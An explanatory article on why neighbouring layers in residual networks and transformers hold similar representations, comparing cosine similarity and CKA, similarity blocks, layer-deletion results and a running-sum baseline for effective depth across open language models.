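# Runs of near-identical layers in residual networks and transformers: small updates or distinct stages?

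## What does it mean for two layers to hold similar representations?

A deep neural network passes its input through a sequence of many layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. In residual networks, first built for image recognition, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input. Once these networks are trained, neighbouring layers often hold very similar lists of numbers, and sometimes the list barely changes over a long run of layers. Researchers disagree about why. Some think such a run makes many small corrections to one estimate, a view called iterative inference. Others see a few distinct stages of computation with short transitions between them. The pattern may also just result from the addition itself, or from how people measure similarity.

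The pattern is puzzling because it fits badly with the usual account of depth, in which early layers detect edges, later ones shapes, and the last ones whole objects. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced residual networks, starts from this account, saying that stacking more layers enriches the "levels" of features. If every layer built a new level, layer 21 should hold something quite different from layer 20, and removing layer 20 should badly damage the network's performance, since layer 21 would receive input unlike any it was trained on. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) pointed out that the layers of trained residual networks instead mostly stay close to their inputs, and that removing one usually reduces accuracy only slightly. This conflicts only with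 the assumption that each layer builds a new level. As the same paper acknowledges, a network can still build a hierarchy of concepts if it uses several layers for each level.

### The running sum

Residual networks began as a fix for a training problem. He and colleagues found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on the images it was trained on. This should not happen, because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input along unchanged. Training did not find that solution, so the new design made "unchanged" the default:

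$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state, the network's vector for one input after $l$ layers, and $F_l(h_l)$ is the update that the next layer computes and adds to it. If the update is zero, the state doesn't change. A "layer" will always mean one such function together with its addition. ResNet-50 is named for its 50 layers of weights, but it has only 16 residual additions and therefore 16 layers in this sense.

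Applying the equation repeatedly gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h_l)$$

so any deep state equals an earlier state plus everything added since. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, contrast this with a plain network, where depth multiplies the signal by one matrix after another and no copy of the input survives. They also note that the sum is only approximate for the original design, which sets negative values to zero after each addition. Their revised design moves that operation inside $F$, and the sum becomes exact.

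In image networks the equation holds only between layers that work at the same resolution. A convolutional network stores an image as a stack of feature maps, grids that record how strongly each filter responds at each position, and it shrinks these grids in steps. Layers that work on grids of the same size form a resolution stage. ResNet-50 has three layers at 56 by 56, four at 28 by 28, six at 14 by 14 and three at 7 by 7. The 152-layer version has the same four stages but puts 36 of its layers into the 14-by-14 one. Between stages, the grids halve in side length and the number of filters doubles, so the network cannot copy the old state forward and has to resample it, typically with a learned linear map. A standard network has only two or three of these transitions, where the architecture itself forces a change of representation.

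In a transformer, the hidden state keeps the same length from the first layer to the last, so there are no resolution stages. A language model holds one hidden state for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer changes it in two steps. Attention brings in information from the states of other tokens and adds the result to the token's state. A feed-forward network then processes each token's new state separately and adds its own result. The layer's update is the sum of the two results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as a residual stream, a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. The stream itself does no processing. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative, and they found hints that certain neurons and attention heads clear information this way.

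### Comparing two hidden states

The simplest comparison takes one input and asks whether its hidden states at two layers point the same way. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle instead, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

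$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}\right)$$

They compute this angular distance on the last token of a text, the only one whose state depends on the whole text, and average over many texts.

If a hidden state of two numbers, (10, 0), receives an update of (0, 2), it becomes (10, 2). The cosine between the old and new states is 0.98, the angle is 11 degrees and the angular distance is 0.06. Yet the update is a fifth as long as the old state and points in a direction in which that state had no component. Two states with a cosine of 0.98 are nearly identical for some purposes, but the second can still contain information that the first lacked.

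Cosine similarity also doesn't measure changes in length. Adding an update of (10, 0) to a state of (10, 0) doubles the state to (20, 0) but leaves the cosine at exactly 1. *FinerCut* (2024), a paper on removing layers from language models, lists this as a drawback of angular distance and tries Euclidean distance as a stricter alternative.

### Comparing two whole representations

Cosine similarity needs two vectors of the same length whose coordinates mean the same thing. Across a resolution boundary the lengths differ, and between two separately trained networks the coordinates have no common meaning, since the order of neurons is arbitrary. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA, for such cases. One runs a set of inputs through the network and writes the hidden states of one layer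 as the rows of a matrix $X$ and those of another layer as the rows of $Y$. These matrices are the two layers' representations. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator seems to compare neurons with neurons, but the same number comes out of comparing inputs with inputs. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between the states of every pair of inputs. The table records which inputs the layer places near each other and which it places apart. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each read off as one long vector. A high score therefore means that both layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, wherever in space the pattern sits.

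Suppose four inputs have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) at one layer, and the next layer rotates them all by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (0, −1), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Every input's new state is perpendicular to its old one, so the cosine between them is 0. But the distances and angles among the four states have not changed, so the two layers have identical tables of pairwise similarities and CKA is 1. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) state in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that CKA reaches 1 only if one representation is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, possibly enlarged or shrunk as a whole.

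This tolerance is useful when comparing different networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical ten-layer networks from different random starting points and checked how often each layer's best match in another network was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, and the best method outside the CKA family found it 45.4 per cent of the time. The tolerance is harder to justify within a single network. Rotating a transformer's entire residual stream doesn't change its behaviour if every weight matrix that touches the stream is rotated to match. But a rotation only between layers 20 and 21 changes what the later layers receive, because they read particular directions.

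Cosine similarity can also be high when CKA is low. Suppose four inputs have states (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) at one layer, and (10, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) at the next. Every cosine is 0.995 because all the states share a large first coordinate. CKA removes that shared part and is 0, because the earlier layer separates only the first two inputs from each other and the later layer separates only the last two. A cosine computed on raw states may therefore mostly reflect an offset common to all inputs. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, avoid this by subtracting the mean state before taking cosines. In the small vision transformer they tested, their cosine and CKA then followed the same trend across layers, and they infer that the residual connections leave little rotation from layer to layer. This agreement is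 some reassurance, though a few extreme inputs can dominate the CKA score.

### Reading a layer-by-layer map

Scoring every layer against every other gives a square grid, which papers usually print as a heatmap. Both axes list the layers from input to output, and each cell's colour shows how similar its two layers are. The diagonal is always at the maximum because it compares each layer with itself, and the grid is symmetric about it. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) drew such heatmaps for image networks of many sizes and found large bright squares in the wider and deeper ones. Each bright square marks a similarity block, a run of consecutive layers much more similar to each other than to the layers outside it.

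The far corners of the square matter most because they compare the first and last layers of the run. In a block spanning layers 9 to 18, a corner score of 0.95 would mean that the whole run holds nearly the same representation. Just past the edge, layers 18 and 19 might score only 0.6, making them less alike than two layers nine steps apart. An edge like this means that a single layer changed the representation a great deal.

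A smooth band along the diagonal can look similar, but it means that each layer resembles its neighbours and the resemblance fades steadily with distance, with no pair of neighbours standing out. Small steps can add up to a complete change. If each layer rotated the state by 2 degrees in the same direction, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.999, but states 45 layers apart would be perpendicular. High similarity between neighbours is therefore not evidence of a plateau, a stretch of depth over which the representation hardly changes. Jiang and colleagues saw both shapes in one architecture. When they trained the model on a small image dataset, its similarity map had a narrow band that led into a plateau in the later layers, whereas training on a large dataset produced a narrow band throughout.

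Some features of these maps depend on which values are plotted. Nguyen and colleagues included the values computed inside each $F$ as well as the states after each addition, and their maps show a fine checkerboard because post-addition states resemble one another more than they resemble the intermediate values. Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern in a 62-layer residual network. When they plotted the two kinds of values separately, layers within one resolution stage were still more similar than layers from different stages. The designers chose where the feature maps shrink before training began, so an edge exactly there is poor evidence for a functional stage, a run of layers that does a different job from the layers around it.

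Gromov and colleagues use a different heatmap layout that is easy to misread. One axis gives the starting layer and the other the number of layers skipped, and they rescale the colours separately for each number skipped. If a cell's colour marks a small distance, that distance is small only relative to other pairs the same number of layers apart.

### Similar states, small updates, same function

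None of these scores measures how a change affects the network's output. One way to examine this is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. A language model's output layer turns the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The logit lens applies that same layer to an earlier hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, to get a prediction. In the two-number example, suppose the output layer scores token A as the first coordinate, and token B as the second coordinate plus 0.9 times the first. Before the update, A leads by 10 to 9. After it, B leads by 11 to 10, so the prediction changes even though the two states have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

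Much of the disagreement over runs of similar layers comes from conflating three claims that such examples show to be distinct. The weakest claim is that the states are similar, meaning that $h_l$ and $h_{l+1}$ score high on some measure. It is also the only one that a heatmap of cosines or CKA scores directly supports.

A different claim is that the updates are small, meaning that $F_l(h_l)$ is short compared with $h_l$. Small updates guarantee similar directions, since an update a fifth as long as the state can turn it by at most about 11.5 degrees. But a large update can also preserve direction, as when it doubles the state. Small updates also don't guarantee a high CKA. In the example with the shared coordinate, updates a tenth as long as the states reduced the score to 0 because they were as large as the differences between inputs. Gromov and colleagues justify removing layers by the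 condition that the layers' combined update is much smaller than the state before them, but they choose which layers to remove by angular distance, which doesn't measure length. This mismatch may matter less than it seems in transformers, because each layer normalises the length of its input.

The strongest claim is that two layers compute the same function, so that $F_l$ and $F_{l+1}$ would return about the same update if both received the same state. Neither similar states nor small updates imply this. Starting from (10, 0, 0), one layer might add (0, 2, 0) and the next (0, 0, 2). The states before and after each step have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the two updates are perpendicular. Conversely, two layers with identical weights could each turn the state by 90 degrees, making successive states perpendicular even though the functions are equal. Gahtan and colleagues make this distinction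 for transformers, treating the similarity of accumulated states as partly a geometric result of addition rather than a measure of what any layer computes. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) give a similar warning about comparing whole networks, which can have similar representations but different outputs, or the reverse. Testing whether two layers do the same work requires feeding both the same state and comparing their updates, or deleting, swapping or repeating layers in a working network and observing the output.

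## In which networks have runs of similar layers been found?

Blocks of similar layers with sharp edges appear mainly in image networks that are large relative to their training data and in text encoders fine-tuned for a single task. In pretrained language models, neighbouring layers usually have very high similarity scores, and the first and last few layers tend to differ from the rest. Across the many layers in between, the representation usually either stays nearly constant or changes gradually, with few sharp edges.

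### Image networks with capacity to spare

Kornblith and colleagues found an early example in a network that was too deep. They trained a plain convolutional network, without residual additions, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and built deeper versions by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy, but going further lowered it. In the version eight times as deep, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. To see whether those layers still improved anything, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's output. In the shallower versions, the classifiers' accuracy kept rising from layer to layer, but in the deepest one it levelled off less than halfway through the network.

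Their 62-layer residual network had no such tail, only the grouping by resolution stage described above. When they compared networks of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper networks seemed to fit between those of the shallower ones.

Residual networks develop a long run of similar layers once they are large enough. Nguyen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 residual networks with 32 to 164 layers of weights, and others up to ten times the usual width, using ten random seeds for each size. The smallest networks showed only the checkerboard. The bright square that marks a long run appeared as depth or width grew, mostly within the last two of the three resolution stages.

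Network size alone doesn't determine whether the similarity block appears. Networks that showed no block when trained on the full dataset developed one when the same architecture was trained on fewer images. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images but a hundred classes, the block needed more depth, so networks with 218 and 224 layers were added. The block seems to depend on how much capacity a network has beyond what the task requires. Jiang and colleagues saw a late plateau only with their small dataset, which also suggests this.

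Adding layers and widening the network both produce a block, but only the results for depth fit the idea that the block is wasted capacity. Going from 56 to 164 layers raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 94.2 to 94.4 per cent, whereas making the networks ten times as wide raised it from 92.0 to 96.0 per cent at 14 layers and from 93.8 to 95.7 per cent at 38.

The block does not depend on residual connections either. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of their networks without these connections, and the wider ones still developed a block. They varied only the width because very deep networks train poorly without residual connections.

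### Why the block differs from one training run to the next

The block's position, size and contents vary with the random seed. Across two training runs of the same network, layers outside the block are somewhat similar to their counterparts, but layers inside it have very low similarity to the other run's block. This suggests that the block doesn't hold a standard intermediate stage of image recognition, because both runs should then arrive at roughly the same one.

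The explanation lies in how CKA weights different kinds of variation. The principal components of a representation are the perpendicular directions along which its inputs spread out, ordered from the widest spread to the narrowest. CKA can be written in terms of them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

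Here $\lambda_i^X$ is proportional to the variance along the $i$-th component of $X$, and $u_i^X$ is the vector of the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. Because the formula multiplies variances, a component with a large share of the variance is weighted by far more than that share.

Suppose two layers each have one component with 90 per cent of the variance and ten more with 1 per cent each. Their CKA is 0.999 if the large components match and the small ones have nothing in common, but it cannexceed about 0.02 if the large components are unrelated, however well everything else matches.

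Nguyen and colleagues found that one component inside the blocks explained a large fraction of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing it almost erased the block from the similarity map, whereas the same operation changed little in networks without a block. Each training run evidently produces its own dominant component, and a few unusual inputs can be enough to create one. The block is therefore good evidence that one component persists through many layers, but weak evidence about the rest of the representation.

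### What deleting layers inside the block costs

To test whether the layers in the block mattered, Nguyen and colleagues deleted them one at a time, working backwards from the end of each resolution stage. They left the residual connection in place, so the hidden state passed through unchanged. Deletions in the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block, but did more harm in networks without one. Across seeds, the drop in accuracy also appeared to depend on the block's size and clarity.

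Classifiers trained on each layer's output gave a matching result. Their accuracy rose steadily through networks without a block, but improved little inside a block. The layers inside the block still computed nonlinear functions of their input, even though classification accuracy barely depended on the results. Each layer contains a step that sets negative values to zero, and this step zeroed about the same proportion of values inside the block as outside it.

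These similarity maps all come from CIFAR networks. The paper's ImageNet networks, trained on larger and more varied photographs, served to compare predictions.

### Text encoders after fine-tuning

Sharp edges also appear in transformers, at least after fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on labelled examples of a task such as judging whether a review is positive. RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA are text encoders from 2019 and 2020, which turn a passage into hidden states but don't write text. When one is fine-tuned for such a task, a special classifier token at the start of the text collects information from the passage, and a small output layer computes the answer from that token's last hidden state.

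Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned three encoders on twelve language tasks and used CKA to measure how similar the classifier token's states were at every pair of layers. In nearly every RoBERTa and ALBERT model, the layers formed two blocks of similar layers, one early and one late, with low similarity between the blocks. When ALBERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the early block covered about the first 10 layers and the late block about the last 14.

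Fine-tuning created this edge. Before fine-tuning, ALBERT's map for the same task showed only a gradual decline in similarity as layers got farther apart. Afterwards, the early layers still resembled those of the pretrained model, but the late layers didn't resemble any of the pretrained model's layers.

Blocks of similar layers are not always unique to each seed. The late block was similar across two fine-tuning runs, unlike the blocks in image networks. Phang and colleagues attribute this to both runs starting from the same pretrained weights, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained every network from scratch.

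All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so every layer computes the same function, yet the representations still split into two groups. An edge in a similarity map can therefore appear even when the layers on both sides compute the same function. RoBERTa, whose layers have separate weights, often had even sharper edges, and Phang and colleagues suggest that separate weights make an abrupt change easier.

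They reasoned that if the late layers barely change the classifier token's state, the output layer should work just as well on an earlier state. So they fed it intermediate states directly, with no further training. For RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, discarding the top 4 of 12 layers lowered the score only from 96.1 to 95.5, and ALBERT could lose a larger fraction of its layers. The directions that the output layer uses must therefore have stayed largely intact, which high CKA alone does not guarantee.

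Below the top layers, the results depended more on the task. Skipping a single RoBERTa layer often made almost no difference, but skipping the first layer seriously hurt performance on several tasks. Skipping more than two consecutive middle layers hurt performance on two tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on judging the sentiment of film reviews fell by a comparable amount only after three or four were skipped.

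ELECTRA mostly lacked the two blocks, with faint versions on three tasks. It also performed very badly without almost any number of its top layers, and retraining the output layer did not prevent a quick drop after one or two were removed. The similarity maps predicted which encoders could lose their top layers. Phang and colleagues speculate that ELECTRA differs because it was pretrained to spot replaced words, while the other two were pretrained to fill in hidden words.

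### Neighbouring layers in language models

For models that generate text, the most common measurement is the cosine between a token's hidden states at consecutive layers. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured it in seven sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open language models. The median was above 0.95 in every size. In the largest, with 175 billion parameters, it was about 0.99 between any two consecutive layers from the second onward. The first layer made by far the largest change.

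A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a turn of about 8 degrees. These turns added up, and Liu and colleagues found that similarity fell as they compared layers further apart, though it stayed high across a gap of a few layers. In a matrix of similarities between layers, this pattern is a band along the diagonal, with a distinctive first layer and no reported edges in the middle. Because of this similarity, a small predictor could use one layer's input to choose which attention heads and neurons the next layer would need, so Liu and colleagues could start loading those parts early.

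Their cosines use raw states, so an offset shared by all tokens could inflate them. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) subtracted each layer's mean state before measuring. Even after this correction, the average cosine between neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens still rose with model size.

In the same paper, Lawson and colleagues also studied what changes between such similar states. They trained one sparse autoencoder on all layers at once, mainly using Pythia, a family of open models built for research. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Since the residual stream carries information forward, they expected a feature that became active on a token to stay active in later layers.

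For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, although that layer differed from token to token. The spread of a feature's activity over layers within one token, measured as variance, was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its spread across all tokens. Features persisted over more layers in larger models, consistent with the higher cosines between neighbouring layers in those models. But neighbouring layers can have a high cosine even when many of the features that describe them differ.

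### Layers far apart

Whether a language model has a similarity block depends on how similar its non-neighbouring layers are. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) computed CKA for every pair of layers in thirteen open models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study ran 512 passages of 128 tokens through each model and averaged the hidden states over the tokens, so the scores measure how similarly two layers arrange whole passages. It counted a pair as highly similar if it scored at least 0.8. The totals and percentages below are calculated from the number of layers.

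| Model | Layers | Neighbouring pairs at 0.8 or more | Other pairs at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 (93%) |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 24 | 23 of 23 | 236 of 253 (93%) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 27 of 27 | 327 of 351 (93%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 34 of 35 | 336 of 595 (56%) |
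| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 25 of 27 | 138 of 351 (39%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 (39%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 (36%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 128 of 595 (22%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 37 of 39 | 158 of 741 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 | 200 of 1,081 (19%) |

Usama and Jung emphasise that highly similar pairs of non-neighbouring layers outnumber highly similar neighbouring pairs by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9. Much of this difference arises because there are more non-neighbouring pairs to count. A network with $L$ layers has $L-1$ neighbouring pairs and $(L-1)(L-2)/2$ others, so the ratio is $(L-2)/2$ when every pair is highly similar. Gemma-2-2B's ratio of 12.0 is exactly this value. The percentage of non-neighbouring pairs that are highly similar is more informative, and it varies widely, from about a fifth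 in the two 14-billion-parameter models to at least four-fifths in five other models.

The paper describes the maps as having three clearly separated phases: an early one, a large middle block and a late one. But some models have too few highly similar pairs to consist of solid blocks, in which every layer is highly similar to every other. Qwen2.5-14B has only one neighbouring pair below 0.8. If that pair marked the edge between two solid blocks, the blocks would together contain at least 552 highly similar pairs, but the whole model has 246. Similarity must therefore fade with distance inside at least one of the two runs. The same reasoning rules out solid blocks throughout Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B. Gemma-2-2B has no neighbouring pair below 0.8, so this threshold detects no edges in it.

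Early and late layers can resemble each other more than either resembles the middle. In Qwen2.5-7B, Usama and Jung group layers 0 to 2 with layers near the output, though they give this late group as layers 19 to 27 in one place and 25 to 27 in another. If the pattern is real, similarity doesn't simply decline with distance between layers, because the last layers bring the arrangement of passages back towards an earlier one.

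They call layers in the same group "functionally equivalent", but their own compression results are evidence against taking this literally. They sorted each model's layers into half as many groups, kept one layer per group and briefly retrained what was left. Gemma-2-2B's perplexity, a measure of next-token error (lower is better), rose from 10.1 to 54.6, even though every pair of its layers had passed the 0.8 threshold.

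### A plateau with a soft edge

A fixed threshold can also hide a real change in the middle of a network. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) followed one small part of the representation through all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 short stories, each written to depict one of 171 emotions. At every layer, an emotion's vector was the average hidden state over its stories minus the average over all emotions. Hollowell tabulated the cosines between all pairs of emotion vectors at each layer and compared each table with that of layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

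The similarity was about 0.89 in layers 0 to 11 and 0.90 in layers 12 to 21. It rose to 0.98 over the next five layers, reached 0.999 in layers 27 to 34, stayed at 0.998 up to layer 40 and fell to 0.95 at the end. A cut-off of 0.8 would have counted the whole network as a single run, but the change was large enough to alter which emotions lay closest together. In the early layers, on average about 7 of an emotion's 10 nearest neighbours were the same as in layer 31, compared with 9.76 in layers 27 to 34.

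This plateau is in the later middle of the network and starts gradually. The largest change between adjacent layers was from layer 21 to layer 22, and even their tables had a similarity of 0.94. The early figure of 0.89 is also weak evidence of what the first layers compute, because a table built from the model's input embeddings, before any layer has run, had a similarity of 0.88 with layer 31's table.

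Hollowell was replicating Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared the two published maps by eye. Claude's emotion geometry appeared to change smoothly from the earliest layers into a single plateau, without Gemma's separate early regime. Both results cover only 171 directions in the hidden states, so the rest of the representation may stabilize at other depths or not at all.

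## How much similarity comes from simply adding updates to a running sum?

Adding updates to a running sum is enough to make neighbouring layers similar late in a network, even if every layer adds something entirely new. But it does not produce sharp boundaries between runs of similar layers, and in most language models the layers are more alike overall than addition alone would make them.

### A network in which every layer adds something new

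Take a network whose state starts at zero, and let each layer add an update of the same length $u$, perpendicular to all earlier updates. Random updates would behave almost the same way, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the state after $l$ layers has length $u\sqrt{l}$. A later state $h_m$ consists of $h_l$ plus updates perpendicular to it, so the dot product of the two states is the squared length of $h_l$, which is $lu^2$. This gives

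$$\cos(h_l, h_m) = \frac{l u^2}{u\sqrt{l}\cdot u\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{m}}$$

and for neighbouring layers the cosine is $\sqrt{l/(l+1)}$.

Gahtan and colleagues derive the equivalent for CKA. They assume that every layer's updates have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the coordinates vary together across inputs, and that updates from different layers are uncorrelated. The states at layers $l$ and $m$ then have covariances $l\Sigma$ and $m\Sigma$. Their covariance with each other is $l\Sigma$, because they share the first $l$ updates. Therefore

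$$\mathrm{CKA}(l, m) = \frac{\lVert l\Sigma\rVert_F^2}{\lVert l\Sigma\rVert_F\,\lVert m\Sigma\rVert_F} = \frac{l}{m}$$

which is the square of the cosine. In a network of 32 layers, the two formulas give these values:

| Layers compared | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 16 and 17 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 31 and 32 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

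The outputs of layers 31 and 32 look almost identical only because the running sum is already large when layer 32 adds its update. That update is as large as layer 2's and differs as much from the sum it is added to, so subtracting either update from the final state would change that state by the same amount.

In *ResiDual*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached an equivalent result for transformers with independent random updates. After rescaling all states to a common size, they found that the difference between neighbouring layers shrinks with depth $l$, roughly as $1/\sqrt{l}$. They called this representation collapse and concluded that later layers add little to the model's capacity. Their calculation supports only the weaker conclusion that late layers receive nearly the same input as one another.

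*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels some layers of language models "idle" because their cosine with the neighbouring layer exceeds 0.95, on the grounds that such layers add little new information. In the network above, every pair of neighbouring layers from 10 and 11 onwards exceeds that threshold, even though no update repeats another.

### Distant layers and sharp edges

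A heatmap of $l/m$ shows a band along the diagonal that widens with depth. At a threshold of 0.8, layer 4 is highly similar to only one later layer, and layer 24 to the next six. Similarity between neighbours rises steadily from the first pair to the last, so no sharp boundaries separate groups of layers. Such a boundary requires an unusual layer. For example, if layer 17's update were four times as long as the others, the CKA between layers 16 and 17 would fall from 0.94 to 0.50.

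Usama and Jung's counts of layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 can be compared with this baseline. For a 36-layer model, it predicts 32 of the 35 neighbouring pairs and 87 of the 595 others. In Qwen3-4B they counted 32 and 114, so addition could account for most of that model's total, although the predicted pairs need not be the ones they found. For a 32-layer model, the baseline predicts 28 of the 31 neighbouring pairs and 65 of the 465 others. In LLaMA-3.1-8B they counted 31 and 376. By this count, that model's neighbouring layers are hardly more alike than the baseline predicts, but its distant layers are far more alike.

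The high cosines in OPT also exceed the baseline. Liu and colleagues found values of about 0.99 from the second layer of the largest model onwards, while a running sum of equal, unrelated updates would not reach 0.99 until layer 50. A long starting state could explain the difference, since real networks start from an embedding of the input rather than zero. If the starting state were ten times as long as each update, even the first cosine would be 0.995.

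### Sixteen language models against the baseline

To compare whole models with this baseline, Gahtan and colleagues reduce each CKA heatmap to one number, which they call effective depth. They group the pairs of layers by distance, but for a model with $L$ layers their formula is equivalent to

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(l,m)}$$

which is one divided by the average of all cells in the heatmap, including the diagonal. It gives 1 if all layers hold the same representation up to rotation and scale, and $L$ if no two layers have anything in common. Substituting $l/m$ for the CKA values gives

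$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is below 2 for any number of layers. A 32-layer network of unrelated updates therefore has an effective depth of 1.94, or 6 per cent of its layers. That percentage invites the conclusion that the other 94 per cent are wasted, when by construction none are.

The measurements cover sixteen open language models on 10,000 passages of web text, with each layer's hidden states averaged over the tokens of a passage. The average CKA in the table follows from the effective depth.

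| Models | Layers | Effective depth | Average CKA | Compared with $2L/(L+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 0.75–0.93 | 32–44% below |
| OLMo-2, three sizes | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 0.85–0.89 | 40–41% below |
| Pythia, five sizes | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 0.68–0.81 | 23–28% below |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 24% below |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 21% below |
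| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 18% above |

The baseline's average CKA is between 0.51 and 0.58 for these depths, so addition explains much, but not all, of the similarity in most of the models. Gemma-3-12B is an exception because a few tokens have very large states, and it too falls below the baseline once all token states have the same length. The remaining gap depends more on model family than on size.

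### Why real layers are more alike than the baseline

The baseline assumes updates of equal size, a starting state of zero and no relation between different layers' updates. Gahtan and colleagues replaced these assumptions with measured values. Using each model's measured update sizes widened the gap between predicted and actual effective depth in fifteen of the sixteen models, and adding the measured starting state made little further difference. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the prediction fell below the actual depth in every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has an actual effective depth of 1.48, the prediction rose from 1.94 with equal updates to about 2.5 with measured sizes, then fell to about 1.06 with measured similarities.

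They conclude that correlated updates largely explain the gap. This fits OLMo-2 and the four smaller Qwen3.5 models well, since their real values are 3 to 9 per cent above the final prediction. The real values are 40 to 44 per cent above it for Llama and Mistral and 89 per cent above it for Gemma, so in those models the prediction from average correlations greatly overstates how alike the layers are.

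Because the correlation is measured with CKA, "correlated" updates arrange the inputs in similar patterns but may point in different directions. Suppose a layer rotates the state by 90 degrees and adds the result to the original. For every input, the update is perpendicular to the state and just as long, so the cosine between the old and new states is 0.71, as it is for layers 1 and 2 of the baseline. The new representation is an enlarged, rotated copy of the old one, so their CKA is 1, compared with 0.50 in the baseline. Some resemblance of this kind is hard to avoid because all layers read from the same stream.

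Networks with random weights also fall below the baseline, so training is not necessary for the gap. Gahtan and colleagues stress that effective depth divided by the number of layers never differs by more than 0.018 between a trained model and its random version, but dividing by the number of layers makes substantial differences look small. For Qwen3.5-2B, the ratios of 0.045 after training and 0.063 with random weights correspond to average CKA values of 0.93 and 0.66. In Llama-3.1-8B, training instead made the layers less alike.

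Checkpoints saved during training show a similar split between families. OLMo-2-13B stayed 40 to 43 per cent below the baseline from its random starting weights through 5 trillion training tokens. Pythia-1.4B began 44 per cent below the baseline at 2 billion tokens and ended 26 per cent below at 300 billion, so its layers became more distinct during training.

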